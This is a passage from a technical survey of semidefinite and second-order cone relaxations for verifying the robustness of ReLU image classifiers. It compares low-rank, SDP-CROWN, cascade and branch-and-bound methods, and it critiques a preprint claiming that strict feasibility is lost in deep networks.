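Chiu and Zhang instead write the full matrix as $P=YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only $r$ columns. Any matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so the solver no longer has to enforce that condition. Their MNIST networks have 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With $r=10$, $Y$ has 9,850 entries, compared with 485,605 distinct entries in $P$.

Let $p_r$ be the smallest margin over feasible matrices of rank at most $r$, and let $n$ be the number of inputs and hidden neurons. Raising $r$ enlarges the feasible set, so

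$$\gamma^\star=p_1\;\ge\;p_2\;\ge\;\cdots\;\ge\;p_{n+1}=p^\star .$$

A low-rank problem is therefore at least as tight as the SDP, but it is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum. The value there is an upper bound on $p_r$, which cannot certify robustness. At $r=1$ the factorised problem is the original search for an adversarial example, so a positive local minimum shows only that the search failed to find one.

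A local solution can make a network look robust when it is not. Suppose the two-neuron network, with $z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, has margin $1.5-z_1-z_2$. The minimum margin over the square is $-0.5$, so the network is not robust. But near $x=(-0.5,0)$ both neurons are off and the margin is constant at 1.5, so a local solver that starts there stays there and returns 1.5.

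A local solver also returns multipliers, and these can settle the matter. At a local solution they satisfy $SY=0$, where $S$ is the dual matrix from weak duality. If $S$ has no negative eigenvalue, then every feasible $P$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{tr}(CP)=b^\top y+\mathrm{tr}(SP)\;\ge\;b^\top y=\mathrm{tr}(CYY^\top).$$

The last step uses $SY=0$. So $YY^\top$ is a global optimum of the SDP itself, and $S$ is the certificate matrix that proves it. (Inequality constraints add terms that are nonnegative for every feasible $P$ and zero at $YY^\top$.)

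If $S$ has a negative eigenvalue with eigenvector $v$, Chiu and Zhang add a column $tv$ to $Y$. This adds $t^2vv^\top$ to $P$ and, after a small correction that restores the constraints, lowers the objective by an amount proportional to $t^2$. The solver then continues from the new point with $r+1$ columns. In the example, one set of multipliers for the local solution is 2 for each ReLU equation and 0 for everything else, which makes the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ about $-0.871$. Since the trace of $P$ is at most 7, the corrected bound from the previous section is $1.5-7\times0.871\approx-4.6$. This bound is valid but very weak, and it shows that the reported 1.5 cannot be taken as proof. Two columns are enough to reach the SDP's optimum of $1.5-2.414=-0.914$.

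The test gives a definite answer only if the multipliers are unique. Chiu and Zhang prove uniqueness when no neuron's input is exactly zero at the solution, and they compare this condition to the usual assumption that training does not get stuck at the corner of a ReLU. A guarantee of reaching the global optimum can also require $r$ to be of order $\sqrt n$, but in their experiments $r = 10$ was enough to reduce the duality gap to $10^{-8}$. The eigenvalue bound needs neither condition. The published algorithm outputs this bound but does not bound the rounding error in the computed eigenvalue.

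Chiu and Zhang tested the method against Euclidean perturbations on three networks from Salman and colleagues. The table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000. α,β-CROWN is a branch-and-bound tool that tightens linear bounds by splitting neurons into their on and off cases. The linear program and the method in the second low-rank column use the tightest intervals that linear programming can give for each neuron's input.

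| Training and radius | Survive PGD | Low-rank SDP | Low-rank SDP with intervals | α,β-CROWN | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 757 | 762 | 672 | 209 |
| Adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 392 | 411 | 248 | 11 |
| LP-based, 1.5 | 505 | 350 | 391 | 316 | 23 |
| Standard, 0.7 | 485 | 187 | 381 | 124 | 37 |

In the first row, at most 12 of the images that survived the attack remain undecided. The intervals make little difference there, but on the network with standard training they double the number of certificates. On a laptop, the low-rank method took 20 to 30 seconds per image without intervals and 38 to 218 seconds with them. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 300 seconds.

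### Multipliers that are not unique

Zhang and colleagues applied the same factorisation to the doubly nonnegative relaxation. They gave $Y$ two columns and required every entry of $YY^\top$ to be nonnegative. These sign conditions remove the uniqueness that the certificate relied on.

For any real network, either a neuron's output or its excess over the input is zero. Suppose a row of $Y$ is zero for this reason. Then the matching row of $P$ is also zero, and every sign condition on that row holds with equality. To first order, these conditions depend only on the two entries of the zero row of $Y$, so any three of them are linearly dependent. The solver can therefore shift weight between their multipliers without violating $SY=0$, and it returns one of infinitely many sets of multipliers. If the resulting $S$ has a negative eigenvalue, another set might still prove optimality.

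Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the best set by solving

$$\max_{y}\ \lambda_{\min}(S(y))\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(y)\,Y=0 ,$$

with the usual sign conditions and with zero multipliers for inequalities that are not tight. The problem is convex. If its maximum is at least zero, some set of multipliers certifies $YY^\top$ as a global optimum. If the maximum is negative, $YY^\top$ is not optimal, but this conclusion requires an extra hypothesis such as strict feasibility. In practice the solver satisfies $SY=0$ only approximately, so the search allows small residuals. By weak duality, this does not endanger the bound.

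The 95% match with the exact optimum comes from 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. Other tests, also with two inputs, varied the width of the hidden layer or stacked hidden layers of four neurons each. Across these configurations, the two-column solver found the relaxation's global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, so most of the misses were local solutions that better optimisation could have improved. The certificate never accepted a suboptimal solution, but the search sometimes timed out before confirming a correct one.

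The search for multipliers is also the main obstacle to larger networks. Zhang and colleagues solved it as an SDP as large as the relaxation that the factorisation was meant to avoid. They timed only the local solver, on networks with $k$ hidden layers of $k$ neurons, all weights equal to 1 and a single input point. Its running time grew roughly linearly, whereas the interior-point solver ran out of memory at $k=11$. The search could stop at the first set of multipliers that makes $S$ positive semidefinite, but they leave a faster version to future work. They also leave open whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks.

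### SDP bounds inside linear bound propagation

The fastest verifiers work backwards from the margin. At each layer they replace $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ with a linear lower bound $g^\top s+h$ that holds for every possible $s$, and then pass $g$ through the weights to the previous layer. They usually find this bound by enclosing $s$ in a box. This works well for maximum-norm perturbations but poorly for Euclidean ones, because the box around an $n$-dimensional ball of radius $\rho$ has corners at distance $\sqrt n\,\rho$ from the center.

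*SDP-CROWN* (2025) keeps the slope $g$ and improves the offset $h$. Its derivation starts from an SDP in which each neuron has its own three-by-three matrix, and a single constraint, the Euclidean limit on the whole layer, links the neurons. The dual of this SDP has a closed form. If $s$ lies in a ball with centre $\hat s$ and radius $\rho$, then for every $\lambda>0$ one may take

$$h=-\frac12\Big(\lambda(\rho^2-\|\hat s\|_2^2)+\frac1\lambda\sum_i\varphi_i^2\Big),\qquad \varphi_i=\min\{c_i-g_i-\lambda\hat s_i,\;g_i+\lambda\hat s_i,\;0\}.$$

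The multiplier $\lambda$ of the Euclidean constraint is the only new parameter in each layer, whereas a conventional SDP needs about $n^2$ variables for a layer of $n$ neurons. Every value of $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune it by gradient steps.

For a ball centred at zero, the best $\lambda$ gives $h=-\rho\|a\|_2$ with $a_i=\min\{c_i-g_i,\,g_i,\,0\}$. The box gives $-\rho\|a\|_1$ for the same slope, which can be worse by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$. The two-neuron network shows the difference if its inputs range over the unit disc. The neuron inputs $s_1=x_1+x_2$ and $s_2=x_1-x_2$ then fill a disc of radius $\sqrt2$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)=(s+|s|)/2$,

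$$z_1+z_2=x_1+\tfrac12\big(|s_1|+|s_2|\big).$$

In the box, both absolute values can reach $\sqrt2$, so $z_1+z_2\le x_1+\sqrt2$ and the bound is 2.414. In the disc, the absolute values sum to at most 2, so $z_1+z_2\le x_1+1$, which gives the exact maximum of 2.

The largest network in the experiments is a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights. At a Euclidean radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images in 73 seconds each, and 72.5% survived the PGD attack. Without the new offset, the same kind of bound propagation certified 2.5%. A much simpler method, which multiplies the largest stretching factors of the weight matrices to bound how fast the output can change, certified 47.5% in about a second. It did well because the researchers had retrained all their test networks to keep those factors small.

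On a small fully connected MNIST network, the original SDP still gave far better bounds than SDP-CROWN. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of images in 2.5 seconds each, whereas Chiu and Zhang reported 53% for their low-rank method, which took about 18 minutes. SDP-CROWN uses a single Euclidean limit per layer, which discards most of the information in $P$ about pairs of neurons.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why SDP-CROWN depends on the retraining. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in another ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. For example, a layer that computes $s_1=x_1+0.1x_2$ and $s_2=x_1-0.1x_2$ maps the unit disc to an ellipse along the diagonal, ten times as long as it is wide. The enclosing ellipse is a disc of radius $\sqrt2$, which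 is ten times too wide in the narrow direction.

Their method keeps the tilted ellipsoid. The SDP then contains a dense matrix condition of the form $\sigma I\succeq M$, where $M$ combines the weights with the multipliers. Checking it exactly at every step would take too long, so Chiu and colleagues use a stronger condition that needs only sums along the rows:

$$\sigma\;\ge\;M_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{l_j}{l_i}|M_{ij}|\qquad\text{for every } i .$$

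For any positive numbers $l_i$, no eigenvalue of $M$ exceeds the largest of these sums, so the condition guarantees $\sigma I\succeq M$ and the bound stays valid. The method also optimises the slope $g$, which SDP-CROWN takes from the box. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples without controlling its stretching factors, these changes raised the share of certified images from 9% to 39.5% and the running time from 8 to 25 seconds per image.

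### Second-order cones and cascades

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep the product variables of the SDP but apply the matrix condition only to selected pairs. If $P\succeq0$, then every two-by-two block on its diagonal is positive semidefinite too, which means

$$P_{ij}^2\le P_{ii}P_{jj}.$$

This is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a condition on a large matrix. Maleki and colleagues start from the triangle relaxation and add a few products of two neuron values. The two neurons can be in adjacent layers, both in the same layer, or both in the preceding layer. Each added product also satisfies the linear inequalities implied by the intervals of its two factors. The method combines the other products in the ReLU equation into a single remainder term with known limits. Adding more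 products can only tighten the bound, as long as the intervals stay the same.

With all products selected, this relaxation gives a bound of $2\sqrt2\approx2.828$ for $z_1+z_2$ over the square in the two-neuron example, between the triangle relaxation's 3 and the SDP's 2.414. The interval inequalities limit the lifted value of $x_1z_1+x_2z_1$ to at most $2+2x_2$. The ReLU equation sets that lifted value equal to the lifted square of $z_1$, so $z_1^2\le2+2x_2$. Similarly, $z_2^2\le2-2x_2$, and the resulting bound on $z_1+z_2$ is largest at $x_2=0$.

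Maleki and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained with the 2018 gradient certificate. Such a network has 392,000 products of an input and a neuron. For their convolutional networks they keep at most 32 products per hidden layer. At 0.1 per pixel on the 500-neuron network, they report these figures:

| Method | Images certified | Minutes per image |
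|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 12.31% | – |
| Second-order cone relaxation | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| SDP | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| Cascade per input: linear, then trimmed SDP | 86.15% | 168.33 |
| Cascade per input: second-order cone, then trimmed SDP | 86.15% | 91.86 |
| Cascade per class: linear, second-order cone, SDP | 86.15% | 70.61 |
| The same, with a trimmed SDP stage | 86.15% | 45.06 |

A cascade tries verifiers from fastest to slowest and stops at the first one that succeeds. It is sound if each verifier is sound, because one valid proof is enough. If the first method takes time $T_1$ and certifies a share $a$ of the inputs, and the second takes $T_2$, the average time per input is $T_1+(1-a)T_2$. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) introduced the version that works on whole inputs. The later version treats each rival class separately, so an input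 with eight easy rivals and one hard one needs a single SDP. It also stops work on an input as soon as the last verifier fails for one class. A trimmed SDP stage adds its constraints in steps and skips those that barely tighten the bound. In the last row of the table, the cascade takes 86.3% less time than the SDP alone. This SDP was unusually slow, however. Raghunathan and colleagues reported about 25 minutes per image in 2018.

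In one example in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, the linear relaxation certified 14% of the images, the SDP certified 22%, and the cascade of the two certified 36%. Since the first two shares add up to the third, the SDP certified none of the images that the linear relaxation had certified. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues report that the SDP solver often failed to converge.

### Against branch-and-bound tools

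Leading entrants in the annual verification competition rely on linear bounds and branching. Chiu and Zhang note that α,β-CROWN won in 2021 and 2022, and *SDP-CROWN* attributes the high rankings of many other tools to bound propagation. The SDP papers test their methods outside competition conditions. They report their own runs of the rival tools, with time limits of 120 to 300 seconds, mostly for perturbations within Euclidean balls, where bounds built on boxes are weakest.

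Under the maximum norm, the results are much closer. Maleki and colleagues compared their second-order cone method with α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify. Where both methods finished, the number of images certified differed by at most eight out of 300 on MNIST and two out of 200 on CIFAR-10, usually in favour of the cone method. The two took similar time on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the cone method took about 305 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN about 120. At a radius 50% larger than in training, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card, while the cone method finished but certified only about 8% of the images.

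A branch-and-bound tool can also use SDP bounds. Chiu and colleagues kept the branching procedure of α,β-CROWN but replaced the bound it computes for each piece. The table compares the result with BICCOS, which adds cutting planes to the same framework. All figures are shares of images under Euclidean perturbations. The methods that branch had a limit of 150 seconds.

| Network and radius | Survive PGD | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching |
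|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, retrained, 1.0 | 50.5% | 40.5% | 32.5% | 44% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons, retrained, 8/255 | 72.5% | 6% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, 0.25 | 98.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

The first row casts doubt on an earlier figure for this network. In the SDP-CROWN experiments, Chiu and Zhang's low-rank method was reported to certify 53% of 200 images, or 106, when 54% survived the attack used at the time. In the newer experiments, only 50.5% survive, or 101 if the sample is the same. Chiu and colleagues say they reused the networks, radii and settings unchanged. If the images were also the same, at least five of the 106 certificates are false. A small difference between the two set-ups could explain the conflict, as could numerical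 error in the low-rank solver or in the intervals it used. Five wrong answers would lose 750 points under the competition's rules.

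## Deep networks whose relaxations lose their interior, 2025

Interior-point solvers need a positive definite feasible matrix. In a preprint of June 2025, Ueda and colleagues reported that the relaxations of ReLU networks tend to stop having one as the networks get deeper, which they called interior-point vanishing. They suggest that this may be why the leading verification tools don't use SDPs, rather than the long running times that researchers usually cite, and that earlier work missed the problem because it did not test networks of practical depth.

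### Measuring the interior

To test whether an SDP in standard form is strictly feasible, Ueda and colleagues ask how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can be:

$$\max_{X,\lambda}\ \lambda\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{tr}\big(A_k(X+\lambda I)\big)=b_k\ (k=1,\dots,m),\quad X\succeq0 .$$

If the optimum is positive, $X+\lambda I$ is feasible and its eigenvalues are all at least $\lambda$. Conversely, if some feasible $X'$ has smallest eigenvalue $\lambda'>0$, then $X=X'-\lambda' I$ and $\lambda=\lambda'$ satisfy the test's constraints. In standard form, the slack of each inequality is an extra diagonal entry, so a positive optimum also means that every inequality can hold strictly.

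They ran this test on fully connected networks with 2 to 16 layers of 20 neurons each, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. For each depth and dataset, they trained five networks and tested ten images on each, for a total of 50 problems. They shrank the images to 5 by 5 pixels to make high-precision computation feasible. They computed the intervals with α-CROWN, a fast bound-propagation method, and deleted every neuron whose upper bound was zero. The solver, SDPA-GMP, used 512-bit numbers, which have about 154 decimal digits, compared with about 16 for double precision.

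| Layers | MNIST: solved | MNIST: average value | Fashion-MNIST: solved | Fashion-MNIST: average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | $2.13\times10^{-5}$ | 100% | $5.79\times10^{-5}$ |
| 4 | 98% | $1.72\times10^{-6}$ | 100% | $4.93\times10^{-6}$ |
| 6 | 98% | $8.06\times10^{-8}$ | 98% | $1.56\times10^{-7}$ |
| 8 | 98% | $3.52\times10^{-9}$ | 94% | $4.98\times10^{-9}$ |
| 10 | 18% | $-4.09\times10^{-10}$ | 26% | $-2.57\times10^{-10}$ |
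| 12 | 2% | $-8.31\times10^{-10}$ | 4% | $-6.90\times10^{-10}$ |
| 16 | 0% | $-1.20\times10^{-9}$ | 0% | $-9.35\times10^{-10}$ |

"Solved" means the solver stopped with a guarantee of optimality. The preprint describes the values as averages over solved problems, but that can't be true of the last row, where the solver solved none.

### Thin or empty?

Ueda and colleagues conclude that the relaxations have no strictly feasible matrix for networks with 10 or more layers, but their table does not establish this conclusively. Any real run of the network gives a feasible $P=\xi\xi^\top$, so $\lambda=0$ is always possible and the true optimum is never negative. The negative averages are therefore numerical errors. From 6 to 8 layers, the value fell by a factor of 23 on MNIST and 31 on Fashion-MNIST. Another drop of that size would put the 10-layer values near $1.5\times10^{-10}$, which is smaller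 than the errors in that row, so a very small positive eigenvalue would be indistinguishable from zero.

With 154 digits of precision, rounding alone is unlikely to cause these errors. The way the test problem is formulated for the solver may contribute. Since $\lambda$ can have either sign, Ueda and colleagues write it as $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ with both parts nonnegative. In the dual of the test problem, the slacks for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are then negatives of each other, so both must be zero. This dual therefore never has an interior, even for a shallow network.

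In an appendix, they repeated the test after removing some of the constraints. Without the ReLU equations, the average stayed positive at every depth: $9.93\times10^{-11}$ at 10 layers, $8.88\times10^{-13}$ at 12 and $6.38\times10^{-16}$ at 16. The interior still gets thinner with depth but shows no sign of disappearing. With the ReLU equations restored and the intervals on hidden layers removed, the average was $1.56\times10^{-8}$ at 8 layers and $8.55\times10^{-10}$ at 10, and it was negative from 12 layers on. The 8-layer value is three to four times that of the full relaxation. The hidden intervals therefore make the interior thinner but account for little of the decline with depth.

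The preprint also tests one problem on each of four MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer, taken from earlier verification papers. The three two-layer networks gave $1.14\times10^{-4}$, $5.29\times10^{-5}$ and $-1.26\times10^{-5}$, and a nine-layer network gave $-1.80\times10^{-4}$. Ueda and colleagues took the last figure as a sign that vanishing gets worse with depth. But they used the ordinary double-precision solver for these tests, and since the true value cannot be negative, the solver's error on the nine-layer network was at least $1.8\times10^{-4}$, which is larger than either positive result.

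### Inactive neurons

The preprint gives two theoretical reasons for the loss of the interior. One is that a deep network is likely to contain neurons that stay off for every allowed input. If such a neuron has the interval $[0,0]$, the interval constraint forces its diagonal entry in $P$ to be at most zero. The neuron's row and column are then zero, so no feasible $P$ is positive definite. *A Primal Approach to Facial Reduction for SDP Relaxations* (2026) uses a two-by-two example of this problem to introduce facial reduction, which here means deleting the row.

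Ueda and colleagues had already deleted the neurons with a computed upper bound of zero, so these neurons cannot explain the results in the table. They argue that the relaxation can still lose its interior because α-CROWN misses some inactive neurons, and a single one is enough. But the argument fails for a missed neuron, because its computed upper bound is still positive.

Take $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ in $[-2,-1]$. The neuron is always off. If the relaxation includes the bound $z\le0$ as an interval $[0,0]$, it has no interior. Without any interval on $z$, the matrix

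$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1.5&0.01\\-1.5&2.4&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

for the variables $(1,x,z)$ satisfies the ReLU equation, because the entries for $z^2$ and $xz$ are equal. It satisfies every inequality strictly. Its leading determinants are 1, 0.15 and 0.00086, all positive, so $P$ is positive definite and the interior is back.

The price is a slightly weaker bound. The one-neuron formula from the 2018 relaxation gives

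$$z\;\le\;\frac{x+\sqrt{-3x-2}}{2},$$

which is largest at $x=-\tfrac{17}{12}$, where it equals $\tfrac1{24}$. If the margin is $1-z$, the relaxation now proves $\tfrac{23}{24}$ when the true minimum is 1.

An interval $[0,u]$ with any $u>0$ also leaves the feasible set with an interior, though a thin one. In this example, it limits the diagonal entry for $z$ to $u^2/9$. If α-CROWN returned $u=0.001$ for the neuron, the smallest eigenvalue of $P$ would be at most about $10^{-7}$. So failing to identify an inactive neuron can produce the tiny values in the table even when the feasible set has an interior.

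The same is true of whole networks. We first assume that the relaxation has no intervals on hidden layers, that $\varepsilon>0$, and that every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero weight. $P$ is a table of inner products of vectors, with a unit vector $\vec e$ for the constant 1. We give input $j$ the vector $\bar x_j\vec e+\delta\vec f_j$, where $0<\delta<\varepsilon$ and the $\vec f_j$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $\vec e$ and to each other. The input constraints then hold strictly.

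For a neuron in the next layer, let $\vec s$ be the vector of its input and $s$ the component of $\vec s$ along $\vec e$. The ReLU equation puts $\vec z$ on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $\vec s$. Since the neuron has a nonzero weight, $\vec s$ is not a multiple of $\vec e$, so the highest point of the sphere, at height $(s+\|\vec s\|)/2$, lies strictly above both 0 and $s$. We can therefore choose $\vec z$ on the sphere near that point, with a small component outside the span of all the earlier vectors. Both inequalities then hold strictly, and $\vec z$ is linearly independent of the earlier vectors. Repeating this for every neuron gives a positive definite feasible $P$ at any depth.

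Hidden intervals do not usually change this conclusion. It still holds if some input strictly inside the ball gives every hidden neuron an output that is strictly below its upper bound and either zero or strictly above its lower bound. All the vectors can then be chosen close enough to the network's run on that input that the interval constraints also hold strictly. For a neuron that is off, $\vec z$ is chosen near the origin. The intervals from α-CROWN are normally wider than the true ranges, so once the neurons with $u=0$ are deleted, the condition should hold for nearly all the networks in the study. "Vanishing" then describes what a solver can detect, and most of these relaxations probably have an interior in exact arithmetic.

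### The bound from the weights

The preprint's other explanation is a theorem that gives an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue in terms of the size of the weights. It starts from a trace bound that propagates from layer to layer. Let $\tilde w$ be the row containing a neuron's bias and weights, $\widetilde W_i$ the matrix of these rows for the neurons that take layer $i$ as input, and $T_i$ an upper bound on the trace of $P[x_ix_i^\top]$. For $n_0$ inputs, the interval constraints give $T_0=(\|\bar x\|_2+\varepsilon\sqrt{n_0})^2$.

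In the vector picture, $\vec z$ lies on the sphere with diameter $\vec s$, so it cannot be longer than $\vec s$. If $Q$ is the block of $P$ for 1 and $x_i$, its largest eigenvalue is at most its trace, which is at most $1+T_i$. Hence

$$\|\vec z\|^2\;\le\;\|\vec s\|^2=\tilde w^\top Q\,\tilde w\;\le\;(1+T_i)\,\|\tilde w\|_2^2 .$$

Adding this up over a layer gives $T_{i+1}=(1+T_i)\,\|\widetilde W_i\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. The left side, $\|\vec z\|^2$, is a diagonal entry of $P$, and the smallest eigenvalue never exceeds any diagonal entry. So

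$$\lambda_{\min}(P)\;\le\;\min_{\text{hidden neurons}}\,(1+T_i)\,\|\tilde w\|_2^2 .$$

A single neuron with a tiny bias and tiny weights therefore forces a tiny eigenvalue, and a deeper network has more neurons that could have both.

Depth can lower this limit only by adding a row with a small enough norm. If every row has norm 1, the limit is $1+T_0$ for a network of any depth, because the $T_i$ grow from layer to layer. Since $1+T_i$ is at least 1, the limit never falls below the smallest squared row norm. To account for the MNIST value of $3.52\times10^{-9}$ at 8 layers, some neuron would need a row of norm below $6\times10^{-5}$, which would make it practically dead. Ueda and colleagues report no row norms, so readers can't check this from the preprint.

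Eigenvalues can also shrink with depth in a way that the theorem doesn't account for. In a chain of single neurons, $z_{k+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_k/10)$ with the first input in $[-1,1]$, each vector is at most a tenth as long as the one before. The diagonal entry of the $k$th neuron is therefore at most $100^{-k}$, while the theorem's limit stays at 0.01 or more. This decline is partly due to the choice of units, since measuring $z_k$ in units of $10^{-k}$ removes the factors of ten. It is unclear whether something similar happened in the trained networks, where the decline by a factor of about 6,000 between 2 and 8 layers on MNIST is still unexplained.

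### Five remedies

Ueda and colleagues tried five changes to the 2018 relaxation.

- **ε-SDP** lets each ReLU equation fail by up to a tolerance, so that the lifted value of $z(z-s)$ may lie anywhere in $[-0.01,\,0.01]$. (This ε is unrelated to the perturbation radius.)
- **LeakySDP** replaces $z\ge0$ with $z\ge0.01s$ and the ReLU equation with $z(z-s)\le0$, which allows slightly negative outputs when $s$ is negative.
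- **B-Remove** drops the intervals on all hidden layers and keeps those on the input.
- **D-Scale** rewrites the SDP in terms of $D^{-1}PD^{-1}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix built from the neurons' upper bounds.
- **W-Scale** divides the weights and biases of each hidden layer by that layer's smallest row norm, and multiplies the last layer by the product of these norms.

The first three are sound because they only loosen constraints. Every real run satisfies $z(z-s)=0$, $z\ge0.01s$ and the constraints that remain after B-Remove, so it stays in the feasible set, and the minimum is still a lower bound on the true margin. D-Scale is a change of variables, so it doesn't change the optimal value. It also doesn't affect whether an interior exists, because $D^{-1}PD^{-1}$ is positive definite exactly when $P$ is.

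W-Scale is sound only if the scaled network computes the same function as the original, which the printed formula does not guarantee when the network has biases. If the first layer's outputs are divided by some number, the second layer's bias must be divided by that number too, but the formula divides it only by the second layer's own norm. For example, the formula turns the network $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x/2)-1\big)$ into $\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1\big)$. At $x=2$, the original network outputs 0 and the scaled network outputs $\tfrac12$. The formula also multiplies the last layer's bias, which should stay unchanged. The method can be repaired by dividing each hidden bias by the product of all norms up to and including its own layer, and leaving the last bias alone.

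For the comparison, the team trained five MNIST networks for each depth, again with 20 neurons per layer, and used ten images at the full 28 by 28 pixels with a randomly chosen rival class. The problems were too large for 512-bit arithmetic, so the team used the ordinary SDPA solver and counted a problem as solved if the primal and dual objectives differed by less than $10^{-6}$. SDP-IP is the 2018 relaxation, and LayerSDP is the 2021 layer-based version with triangle cuts.

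| Method | 2 or 4 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Remove | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| ε-SDP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| SDP-IP (2018) | 100% | 100% | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| D-Scale | 100% | 100% | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| W-Scale | 100% | 100% | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| LeakySDP | 100% | 98% | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
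| LayerSDP (2021) | 100% | 100% | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The abstract's claim that the new methods solve 88% of the problems that existing ones could not is based on the B-Remove and SDP-IP rows. SDP-IP failed on 144 of the 350 problems (41%), and B-Remove solved 127 of those.

W-Scale addresses the small eigenvalues in the theorem on weights, but the solver did no better with it. After the scaling, no rescaled row has a norm below 1, so those rows can no longer force a small eigenvalue. LeakySDP hardly changes the problem because it keeps the hidden intervals, whose lower ends are zero or more, and these rule out the negative outputs that the leaky inequality was meant to allow. Of the two older methods, LayerSDP did worse, possibly in part because of its triangle cuts. For a neuron that is always on, the cut turns $z\ge s$ into an equality, so the program in standard form has no strictly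 feasible point.

The smallest eigenvalue is also a poor predictor of success. With the hidden intervals removed, its average was negative at 12 layers in the high-precision test on small images, but SDPA solved all 50 of the full-size problems in that form.

None of these percentages is the share of images certified. A solved problem may have a negative optimal value and so fail to certify the image, while an unsolved one may still yield a certificate through the eigenvalue correction. Ueda and colleagues do not apply that correction, so their study does not show how many robust inputs a verifier that does would fail to certify because of the lost interior.

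The correction needs a cap on the trace of $P$. B-Remove drops the intervals from the SDP, but the verifier can still use them afterwards to compute this cap. Real runs of the network satisfy the intervals whether or not the SDP includes them, so the cap still gives a valid bound on the true margin. The trace bound above could be used instead, but for 16 layers of 20 neurons with rows of norm 1 it exceeds $10^{20}$, which makes it useless if the computed eigenvalue has any error.

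### Whether hidden intervals do harm

All three loosened programs can give weaker bounds than LayerSDP. Ueda and colleagues compared the optimal values and found a relatively large loss for ε-SDP, and no major loss for LeakySDP or B-Remove. The loss for ε-SDP occurs because, for $s=0$, a tolerance of 0.01 on $z^2$ lets the output reach 0.1, and the error can grow through the following layers.

They conclude from the B-Remove results that hidden intervals are a holdover from linear relaxations, which need them to build the triangle. They argue that in an SDP these intervals add little tightness and damage the interior. They advise testing any constraints added to an SDP on networks with at least 10 layers, and ideally more than 20.

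For these small networks, the evidence is strong on solvability but not on tightness. The tightness comparison uses only problems that every method solved. LayerSDP solved 2% of the problems at 10 layers and none at greater depths, so the averages give almost no evidence about the depths where B-Remove is needed. Earlier experiments on wider networks also suggest that hidden intervals do matter for tightness. The 2018 SDP lost most of its certificates without them, and better intervals helped both SDP-FO and Chiu and Zhang's low-rank method. Even if the average optimal value changes little, the bounds for many images could drop from just above zero to just below.

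The intervals therefore seem worth keeping when the solver succeeds with them. B-Remove is a sound fallback when it fails, and a verifier can also run both programs and use the better of the two checked bounds.

*Guaranteed Slater Conditions for the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2026) offers a gentler way to loosen an SDP. It deals with SDPs from physics that constrain possible quantum field theories and often lack strictly feasible points. One of its constructions adds a slack variable to the constraints and a penalty to the objective that pushes the slack towards zero. Every feasible point of the original problem stays feasible with zero slack and the same objective value, so the new optimum is still a rigorous bound and may equal the old one. ε-SDP has no such penalty, so the minimisation will use the full tolerance wherever that lowers the margin. Zhang and colleagues similarly allow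 small residuals in their search for multipliers, which gives that search an interior.

### Solver tolerances

Ueda and colleagues chose SDPA and its high-precision version over MOSEK mainly because SDPA comes with multiple-precision arithmetic. They also distrusted MOSEK's tolerances. One setting accepts solutions that slightly violate the constraints, and they saw errors of about $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ in the equations. Another allows slightly negative eigenvalues. They confirmed from SDPA's open-source code that it strictly enforces the semidefinite condition, but they could not examine MOSEK in the same way.

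A solver with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ cannot distinguish a thin interior from none, because an error of that size is nearly 300 times the average value at 8 layers on MNIST. This is a good reason to avoid MOSEK when measuring an interior. The error matters less for certification, since a checked bound accounts for the violation whichever solver produced the multipliers.

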